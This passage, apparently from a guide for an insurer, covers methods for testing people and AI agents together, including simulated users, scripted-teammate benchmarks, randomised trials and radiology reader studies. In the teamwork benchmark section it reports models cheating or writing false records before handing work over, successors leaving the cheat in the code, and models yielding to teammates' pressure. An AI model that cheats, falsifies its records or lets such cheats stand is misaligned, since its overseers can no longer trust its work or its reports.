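The conversations help explain this. Only 34% went the way a benchmark assumes, where the person gave the model the question almost word for word and submitted its answer. More than 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer on questions that GPT-4o always got right alone. In 36% of these, the model had given the correct answer but the person did not use it. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out a number.

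On questions that a model almost always failed alone, the model produced the right answer during nearly half of the successful conversations, which suggests that people's wording helped the models too. When people answered before consulting the chatbot, it led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, made the same kind of comparison on a higher-stakes task. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

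The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. In each scenario, participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

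The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model. The table compares these solo runs with the models' responses to the participants.

| Model | Best course of action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

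The participants did far worse. In all three groups that used a model, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was equally good at choosing a course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The models' knowledge was therefore lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition to only about two-thirds of participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left out information the model needed, though in seven of those the person supplied more later. Second, participants failed to use much of what they received. A model typically suggested about two conditions, of which only 34% were right. Participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, since only 39% of the conditions in their final answers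 were right.

The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may explain part of the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when working alone, they had more chances to be right. This does not affect the comparison with the control group, whose answers the researchers scored the same way.

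The trial took place in 2024, so its figures do not describe current models, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models would do better with real users. The participants also did not feel ill or frightened. The design is still worth copying because it includes a control group, which corresponds to the insurer's present way of working. Without that group, the researchers could have shown that people using the models did worse than the models alone, but not that the models failed to help them.

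A conventional benchmark would not have revealed the problem. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%.

### Simulated users

Recruiting a thousand people for every version of an agent is impractical, so many testers let a language model play the user. In the τ-bench tests by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a setting in which the simulated user can also act.

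The setting is technical support for mobile phones. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming. The simulated customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as checking the signal or turning off aeroplane mode. Neither side can operate the other's tools, so the agent has to tell the customer what to do and rely on what the customer reports.

A program builds each task by combining small faults. One part of the code introduces a fault, such as aeroplane mode being on, another contains the action that fixes it, and a third checks whether the phone works. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114. The insurer could similarly generate test claims by combining known problems, such as a missing report, an expired policy and an inflated bill.

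To find out how much splitting control of the tools between agent and customer reduces success, the researchers also ran a version without a customer, in which the agent controlled all the tools itself. Success on the first attempt was around 20% lower when the agent had to guide a customer, although the faults and solutions were the same. With the customer, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Newer models probably do better, but comparing the two versions is still a good way to distinguish an agent that cannot solve the problem from one that cannot explain the solution.

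Simulated users make mistakes, such as departing from their instructions. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% in the older shop tasks, with 12% critical errors. The rates were lower in the phone tasks, at 16% and 6%, because the software limits what the simulated customer can see and do. An agent can therefore fail because of the simulated user's mistake, so the insurer should read a sample of failed conversations before blaming the agent. The limits that reduce these mistakes also make the simulated customer less realistic. It waits for the agent's request before using its phone, whereas a real customer may already have restarted it.

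The choice of simulated user is part of the test. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports τ²-bench results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer and more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks, so its scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. The paper also excludes crashed runs, including those caused by malformed tool calls, provided that at least 90% of runs finished. If 90 of 100 runs finish and 72 succeed, the reported score is 80%, but an organisation that had to deal with the crashes would see 72% of its runs succeed.

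*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) simulates closer teamwork. An agent and a simulated person, played by GPT-4o, share a workspace where they plan a trip, write the related-work section of a paper or analyse a table of data. Either can edit the work or send a message without waiting for a turn. The simulated person has task information that the agent can't see, such as preferences left out of the first request, so the agent has a reason to ask questions.

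The researchers measured how often a team delivered a result within the step limit and scored the quality of the delivered results. In travel planning, GPT-4o working alone delivered 87.3% of the plans, with an average quality of 0.591 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the simulated person, it delivered only 74.5%, but their average quality rose to 0.641. If undelivered plans count as zero, the agent alone scores higher than the team, at 0.516 to 0.478. The insurer also has to decide how to score claims that a reviewer and an agent are still discussing when the customer's deadline passes.

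Real users also tried the system through a website. They preferred the best collaborative agent's work to that of an agent working alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. However, people may well favour work they helped shape, and nobody did the tasks without an agent. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the cases with real users and failures of situational awareness in 40%.

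### How well simulated users predict real ones

A simulated user is useful for evaluation only if its results resemble those of real people. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their trial in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave GPT-4o the scenario and the two questions, and told it to use simple language, invent no symptoms and consult the other model.

| | Models alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
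|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Best course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Below 44.2% |

The simulated patients identified conditions less well than the models did alone, as real people do, but the drop was much smaller. They chose a course of action about as well as the models alone, so the simulation did not reproduce that part of the problem at all.

The overestimate matters more because the simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people found difficult. For choosing a course of action, a 10-point difference between scenarios among simulated patients corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points among people, with wide margins of error. For identifying conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real performance. Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either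 all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

*ChatBench* also trained a simulator on real conversations about 237 of its questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows the correlation between each method's per-question accuracy and that of real people using the same model, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8B |
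|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so simulated users all succeeded on far too many questions. Training helped, although for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than testing the model alone. Training requires a large set of real conversations, and results on multiple-choice questions do not show that the method would work for an insurer's reviewers.

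These two comparisons point to the errors that simulation is most likely to hide. A person may leave out a vital fact, ask a question that suggests its own answer ("Could this be related to stress?"), or pick the wrong suggestion from several. People also trust answers for poor reasons. One of the medical participants explained a choice by saying the AI seemed confident. Kulveit and colleagues add that simulated users probably underrepresent cognitive biases, tiredness, emotions and the variety of real people. A simulated reviewer would read the last file of a four-hour shift as carefully as the first, so it could not show the insurer the queue speed at which human reviewers stop catching errors.

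The insurer can still use a simulated reviewer to find faults in the agent. If the agent never asks for the date of the damage when the simulated reviewer withholds it, the agent will probably not ask a real reviewer either. Before using simulated results to choose between two designs, the insurer should have real reviewers decide a few dozen of the same claims and check whether they and the simulated reviewer find the same ones difficult.

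### Scripted teammates

Another way to replace people is to write the teammate's lines in advance. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used this method for the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which they released in November. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight dimensions of teamwork taken from research on human teams. They based 94 tasks on real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the rest from existing benchmarks and datasets.

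The model under test works in a team of two to five members. One teammate follows a branching script of fixed lines. Other language models label each message from the model under test, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the scripted teammate's next line. Any remaining teammates are ordinary language models. Code checks the final result, such as the team's answer or the state of its files.

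Each task has three versions. In the first, the model works alone with all the facts. In the second, it works in a team whose scripted member behaves well. In the third, which is run three times, that member causes a planned problem. Only tasks the model solved alone count towards its score, so a failure reflects its teamwork rather than its ability. The second version separates models that struggle in any team from those that struggle only when something goes wrong.

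The table lists the dimensions with the average scores of five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated from the published results.

| Dimension | Planned problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate fakes or conceals a result and wants the model's help in covering it up | 100 |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate keeps pushing for a dangerous shortcut | 96 |
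| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate has the deciding fact but does not see that it matters | 88 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has cheated or written a false record before handing over | 81 |
| Taking initiative | The team needs something that is nobody's job | 73 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact becomes upset and withdraws | 45 |
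| Handling conflict | A teammate presses for a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16 |

Across the 18 models at their default settings, overall scores ranged from 19.1 for gpt-oss-120b to 76.6 for Gemini 4 Argon, which reached 82.2 with more reasoning effort. The planned problem lowered every model's score by at least 20 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.9% in the normal team and 76.5% with the planned problem. gpt-oss-120b scored 64.6% in the normal team, on tasks it had solved alone, and 19.1% with the planned problem. Models of nearly equal general ability still differed by up to 11 points as teammates.

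The low score for conflict is less serious than it sounds, because the flagship models' deals were worth 95% of the best possible total on average. In one task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points to the two groups together, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to leave. The takeover results are more worrying. The flagship models passed 97% of the tasks when they started the work themselves, but 81% when they inherited it from a model that had cheated. In 44 of their 56 failed coding takeovers, the cheat was still in the final code. If one of the insurer's agents hands a half-finished claim to another, the second may keep an error that it would not have made itself.

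In 45% of the failed runs across all 18 models, the model named or questioned the problem but then gave in or left it unresolved. When models missed opportunities to take the initiative, however, they usually had not noticed what the team needed. In a separate study of an earlier round of runs, three leading models acted on such needs in 92% of runs on quiet simulated workdays but 72% on busy ones.

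The score counts only the tasks a model solves alone, so it covers 238 tasks for GPT-6 Astra, 186 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 129 for gpt-oss-120b. Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on a common set of tasks and found the scores changed little. But a buyer also needs to know how many tasks the model can do at all, because an agent that works well with others on the few claims it understands is of limited use. The researchers say someone still has to test whether the score predicts how much a model adds to other teams.

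The scripts make the tests repeatable, which is difficult with people and even with simulated users. But real colleagues vary more than the scripts allow, and none of the live teammates was a person. The insurer could write its own scripts from past disputes. In one script, the reviewer wants to clear the queue by Friday and asks the agent to leave out the missing plumber's report. In another, the reviewer knows that the contractor has a record of fraud but mentions it only if asked. These scripts would test how the agent treats a difficult reviewer. To test the reviewer, the insurer has to plan the agent's behaviour instead, as it does with seeded errors.

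### Expert feedback between attempts

People can also take part without working alongside the agent. In *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), experts comment on the agent's finished work and the agent tries again. The benchmark has 322 real jobs in fields such as engineering, writing and accounting, all from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and the agent completed a job only if it met every criterion they had marked as critical or important. If it failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong with each part.

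| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after feedback | Failed jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The rescue rate is the share of retried jobs that passed. Those passes could come from the experts' advice or just from having a second try, since agents often fail a task once and succeed the next time. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no second attempts without feedback, so they cannot separate the two. The insurer could easily add this control by returning, say, 200 wrong proposals to its agent, half with a reviewer's comments and half with only a request to try again. If the agent corrected 40 of the first half and 25 of the second, the comments would account for about 15 of the 40 corrections.

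The experts also judged the first attempt against the same criteria that decided whether the second one passed, so their comments showed the agent where it had lost marks. The insurer's reviewers lack this advantage because they do not have the panel's decision. In a realistic version, they would comment from the file alone, and the panel's decision would be used only for scoring.

Yi and colleagues also calculate that the extra human work pays for itself when the job is worth more than the added cost divided by the added chance of success. If feedback costs an average of $10 per job and raises the completion rate by 11.5 percentage points, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $87.

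### The argument for testing teams

Some researchers want the whole field to test people and AI together, for reasons beyond forecasting a product's performance more accurately. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2025 for "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI systems solve tasks jointly. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument and say they mainly want an economy in which human work remains relevant. They suggest recruiting online workers for such tests, running permanent competitions, and using randomised trials to measure the value of each change to the team.

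Kulveit and colleagues observe that developers improve what benchmarks measure. A benchmark that compares AI alone with humans alone rewards systems that replace people. It doesn't measure whether a system asks good questions, admits uncertainty, adapts to a partner's aims or helps the partner learn. It can also miss dangers that appear only when a person and a system work together, such as someone using a chatbot to develop a weapon.

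This argument about incentives rests on economic theory and examples, not on a measurement of how far benchmarks have pushed companies towards replacing workers. The medical trial gives the insurer a more direct reason to test with people, because neither the models' solo scores nor the simulations showed that the models failed to help their users.

Testing with people is slow and expensive. Researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit participants and pay them, and by the time they finish, the developer may have released another model. The results are also hard to repeat. In *HiLSVA*, Ai, Do and Wang (2026) tested a system for scientific visualisation with twelve people and three levels of autonomy. They point out that differences in participants' background and expertise make large, reproducible benchmark-style tests difficult. If a new version of the insurer's agent scores two points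 higher with a new group of reviewers, the improvement may be due to the reviewers.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share platforms and participants, as clinical trials already do through companies that specialise in recruitment. They also divide testing into three tiers, which use the system alone, substitutes for people, and real participants, so that the most expensive tests are kept for systems close to deployment. These measures answer the objection about cost better than the one about repeatability. To make its test easier to repeat, the insurer can keep the claims, screen and scoring fixed, describe the reviewers it recruits, and have some of them also work with the old version of the agent.

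The evidence on simulated users suggests a limit on the second tier, which Kulveit and colleagues intend for rapid screening and early design. If simulated results hardly track human ones, the insurer might discard the screen layout that would have worked best with people. It is safer to reject a design at this stage for a specific fault that a person would also encounter, such as an agent that hides the missing report, than for a slightly lower average score.

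The third tier can be fairly cheap for a single organisation. In the insurer's planned trial, reviewers decide 300 claims with the agent, at 6 minutes each, and 300 without it, at 15 minutes each. That takes 105 hours, or $6,300 at $60 an hour. Repeating only the part with the agent for all 72 combinations of claim type, experience, screen and instructions would cost about $130,000. The insurer can use the first two tiers to remove instruction versions that make the agent fail outright, then spend its reviewers' time on the few combinations left.

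## Controlled studies with people

In the insurer's planned trial, reviewers decide 300 claims with the agent and 300 similar claims without it. If reviewers could choose when to use the agent, they might save it for the tedious files, and the insurer could not separate the agent's effect from the effect of the different files. Randomisation avoids this by leaving the choice to chance. The insurer can randomise reviewers, claims or periods of work, depending on what it wants to find out.

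### What to randomise

The simplest design randomly assigns half of the reviewers to work with the agent for two months and the other half to work without it. Bean and colleagues similarly assigned members of the public to chatbots or to their usual sources. Reviewers stay in the same group throughout, so the insurer can see what happens as people get used to the agent. But this design needs the most people, because a few unusually good reviewers in one group can make it look as if the agent had an effect.

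The insurer could instead randomise claims within each reviewer, with the software choosing at random whether each claim comes with the agent's proposal. Each reviewer then handles both kinds of claim, so differences in general skill largely cancel out. The weakness is spillover. A reviewer who has seen the agent flag inflated bills may start looking for them on claims that come without a proposal, which shrinks the measured benefit.

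In a crossover, each reviewer works for a longer period in one condition and then switches. Half start with the agent and half without it, so that a general trend, such as reviewers getting faster, affects both conditions equally. The insurer can also rotate the claims:

| | First two weeks | Next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Claims A, with the agent | Claims B, without it |
| Group 2 | Claims A, without the agent | Claims B, with it |

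Each set of claims is reviewed both with and without the agent, and no reviewer sees the same claim twice. The agent's lasting effects are still a problem, because group 1 may have learned something from it before working alone.

### Varying the agent, the rule and the workload together

A factorial design varies several factors and tests every combination. Suppose the insurer compares two agents, two review rules (approval of every proposal, or command by veto) and two workloads (25 or 60 claims an hour). With 800 claims, each of the eight combinations gets 100. To measure the effect of workload, the insurer compares the 400 claims reviewed at 25 an hour with the 400 reviewed at 60. It can use the same 800 claims to compare the agents and the rules.

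The design also shows whether the factors affect each other. These are invented results, averaged over the two review rules:

| Correct decisions | 25 claims an hour | 60 claims an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 93% | 87% |
| Agent B | 92% | 90% |

An insurer that tested only at the slower speed would choose A, the worse choice if the workload later rises. A drops six points at the faster speed and B drops two, so the interaction is four points. Singh and Szajnfarber's simulation showed a similar interaction between architecture and terrain.

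Detecting a four-point interaction takes four times as many claims as detecting a four-point overall difference between the agents, because the interaction is estimated as a difference between two differences, which doubles the margin of error.

The insurer also can't randomize everything by claim. A workload applies to a whole shift, and a reviewer who got a different agent with each claim would never learn how far to trust either one. The insurer would have to assign workloads by shift and agents by reviewer or by week.

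### How much 1,000 judgments are worth

If 20 reviewers judge 50 different claims each, the insurer has 1,000 judgments, but they are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, because a careless reviewer is careless on many claims. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. With m claims per reviewer, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

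1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 1,000 judgments provide as much information as about 290 independent ones. At an average accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.9. Even a ρ this small means that, at that average, reviewers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points.

Giving the same reviewers more claims hardly helps:

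| Reviewers | Claims each | Judgments | Equivalent number of independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 290 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 385 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 |

With 20 reviewers, the last column can never exceed 20 / 0.05, or 400.

Claims are a second source of variance. If all 20 reviewers judge the same 50 claims, one odd claim affects 20 judgments. Suppose differences between claims account for another 20% of the variation. Relative to a single judgment, the variance of the average is then

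0.05 / 20 + 0.20 / 50 + 0.75 / 1,000 = 0.00725,

which is what about 138 independent judgments would give.

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power to detect a rise in accuracy from 85% to 93.3%, the augmentation in the earlier example, the insurer needs about 216 independent judgments in each condition. Its planned 300 would be enough if the judgments were independent. But if it randomises reviewers and each decides 25 claims, the design effect is 2.2, so it needs about 475 claims and 19 reviewers per condition. A crossover needs fewer, because each reviewer works in both conditions and their general skill affects both results.

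### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised tasks within each person. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 developers to list real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour.

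Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. An insurer that only asks its reviewers whether the agent saves time could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

The forecasts also improved the estimate. On raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the coin flips happened to send slightly harder tasks to that side. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

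log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the error. A β of 0.174 corresponds to 19% more time. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not influence the forecasts. The insurer could ask a senior adjuster to rate each claim's difficulty beforehand and use the ratings in the same way.

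The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In a sample of screen recordings, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was banned. The setting also favoured the humans, who knew their projects well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result provides little evidence about current ones.

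### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and believes the true speed-up is probably larger.

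Some developers and tasks never entered the study. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

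Randomisation cannot correct for this, because developers withheld the tasks before random assignment. Suppose AI cuts the time taken by 60% on three tasks in ten and by 5% on the rest. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the average saving is 21.5%. If developers withhold every task with the 60% saving, the study will find a 5% saving, however many tasks it includes.

This also happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the later data and compared METR's overall speed-up of about 6% with the speed-up for other possible mixes of tasks and developers. The speed-up came to 20% under assumptions that deliberately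 favoured a large effect, so the estimate depends heavily on work that nobody observed.

METR also found it hard to measure time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long either task had taken. The insurer will have the same difficulty if one reviewer supervises several agents. It could measure claims completed per shift instead of minutes per claim.

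Each remedy has a drawback. Randomising developers instead of tasks removes the reason to hold back particular tasks, but it makes people more likely to refuse to take part at all and reduces statistical power. Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents withholding. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers all built the same simple web server, some with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues report that this study found a 56% speed-up, but they say its task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the AI's training data.

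The insurer is better placed than METR because it assigns the claims, so its reviewers cannot choose which ones enter the trial. It should still count everyone who declines to take part and every claim that a reviewer leaves unfinished, separately for each condition.

### A laboratory trial that randomised people

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned each to work with or without language models. Randomising people suited a task that takes weeks to learn, because novices keep what they learn from a model after they lose access to it. The researchers gave them five practical biology tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The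 researchers blocked such models for the other 76. All participants received the same four-hour introduction to language models before randomisation, so training could not explain a difference between the groups.

To guard against bias, the researchers had an independent statistician assign the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. This mattered because the researchers relaxed the pass mark for one task after the study had ended. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not choose a mark that favoured either group.

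The researchers also chose in advance the completion of three core tasks as their primary endpoint, the single result they would treat as the main test. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

With nine successes in total, however, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, a difference that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect. The tasks proved much harder, and at the 6.6% success rate observed without AI, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

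Other results were more favourable to AI. On a task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second difference is statistically significant but is weaker evidence, because people dropped out after randomisation, so those who remained in each group may have differed. When the researchers divided the tasks into steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21 of 22. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with language models, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

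The insurer can use the same approach for rare errors. Besides counting wrong payments, it can record whether reviewers opened the missing report, questioned the bill and asked for a correction. These steps happen often enough for a small trial to detect a difference, though taking them more often does not guarantee better decisions.

The choice of task also matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as "4.16×", which is a ratio of odds, while accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The participants and tasks differed from those of Hong and colleagues, so physical work may not explain the whole contrast. But an insurer that tests its reviewers with a quiz on policy clauses could see a gain that doesn't carry over to their work on real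 claims.

### Readers who see every case with and without AI

Medical imaging has the most developed methods for measuring how much AI helps a professional. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) interpret many patients' scans with and without AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a reader study when a clinician has to interpret a device's output, according to Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023).

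In the fully crossed version, every reader interprets every case in both conditions. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains that researchers present the cases in random order and often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case, so readers are less likely to remember it. A reviewer may remember a strange insurance claim for longer than a scan, which is a reason to prefer the rotation in the table above.

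Readers usually rate how likely each patient is to have the disease. The researchers then calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the usual statistical model. The score of reader j in condition i is

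θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the condition, here working with or without AI.
- Rⱼ is the reader's general skill.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is how far this reader's response to AI differs from the average response.
- εᵢⱼ is random error, including the luck of which cases are in the study.

The errors are correlated because all the readers read the same cases, so an easy set raises all the scores. Cov₁ is the covariance between one reader's errors in the two conditions. Cov₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition, and Cov₃ is the covariance between two readers' errors in different conditions.

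Subtracting one condition from the other removes μ and Rⱼ. With r readers, the model implies that the variance of the average difference is

(2 / r) [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)].

Good and bad readers can therefore take part in the same study without making the estimated effect of AI less precise, as long as AI helps them about equally. Adding cases reduces the error variance and the covariances but not σ²(τR), the variance in AI's effect between readers. If AI raises the AUC of some readers and lowers that of others, the study needs more readers to estimate the average effect precisely.

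Hillis and Schartz show how this affects the size of a study, using data from five radiologists who had examined two kinds of MRI scan for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The table gives the number of cases a similar study needs for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

| Readers | Conclusion applies to | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Similar readers and similar cases | 213 |
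| 6 | Similar readers and similar cases | 170 |
| 8 | Similar readers and similar cases | 134 |
| 5 | These five readers and similar cases | 126 |
| 5 | Similar readers and these cases only | 166 |

With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough to draw a conclusion about similar readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers. If the insurer has five adjusters and all of them will use the agent, it can reasonably treat them as fixed and test fewer claims. If it plans to hire more, it needs the larger number.

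The fully crossed design also needs fewer readers and readings. Eight readers who each interpret 134 cases in both conditions produce 2,144 readings. If each reader works in only one condition, reaching the same statistical power takes 20 readers and 2,700 readings.

Most of these studies take place under artificial conditions. Petrick and colleagues note that readers often see only the images and the AI's output, without the patient's history. Researchers also include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them with cancer.

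Petrick and colleagues point out that a higher share of diseased cases does not by itself change the shares of diseased and healthy patients whom readers classify correctly. But readers may miss more cancers when cancer is rare, as people did in the baggage-screening task, so a reader study may overstate the share they would catch in ordinary work. Researchers accept this because they want to compare reading with and without AI, and the comparison can hold even if both scores are too high. The comparison could still be misleading if AI makes readers less attentive mainly when cancers are rare.

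### MASAI and the test of a whole workflow

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in a national screening programme. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore tested a new way to allocate work as well as the AI's advice.

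The researchers randomised the women who came for screening. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 were in the AI group and 52,872 in the group with standard double reading. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These errors surface later, as when an insurer learns of a wrongful refusal from a customer's complaint.

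*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer that it correctly cleared.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
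| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The margin was 20%, so the confidence interval for the ratio between the two interval-cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the condition.

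The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline says it does. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.41). The stronger case for AI is that interval cancers did not rise beyond the margin while radiologists did much less work. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, from Lund University, which led the trial, puts the reduction in reading at 44%. An insurer would probably welcome a cut that large in review work if serious errors did not rise meaningfully.

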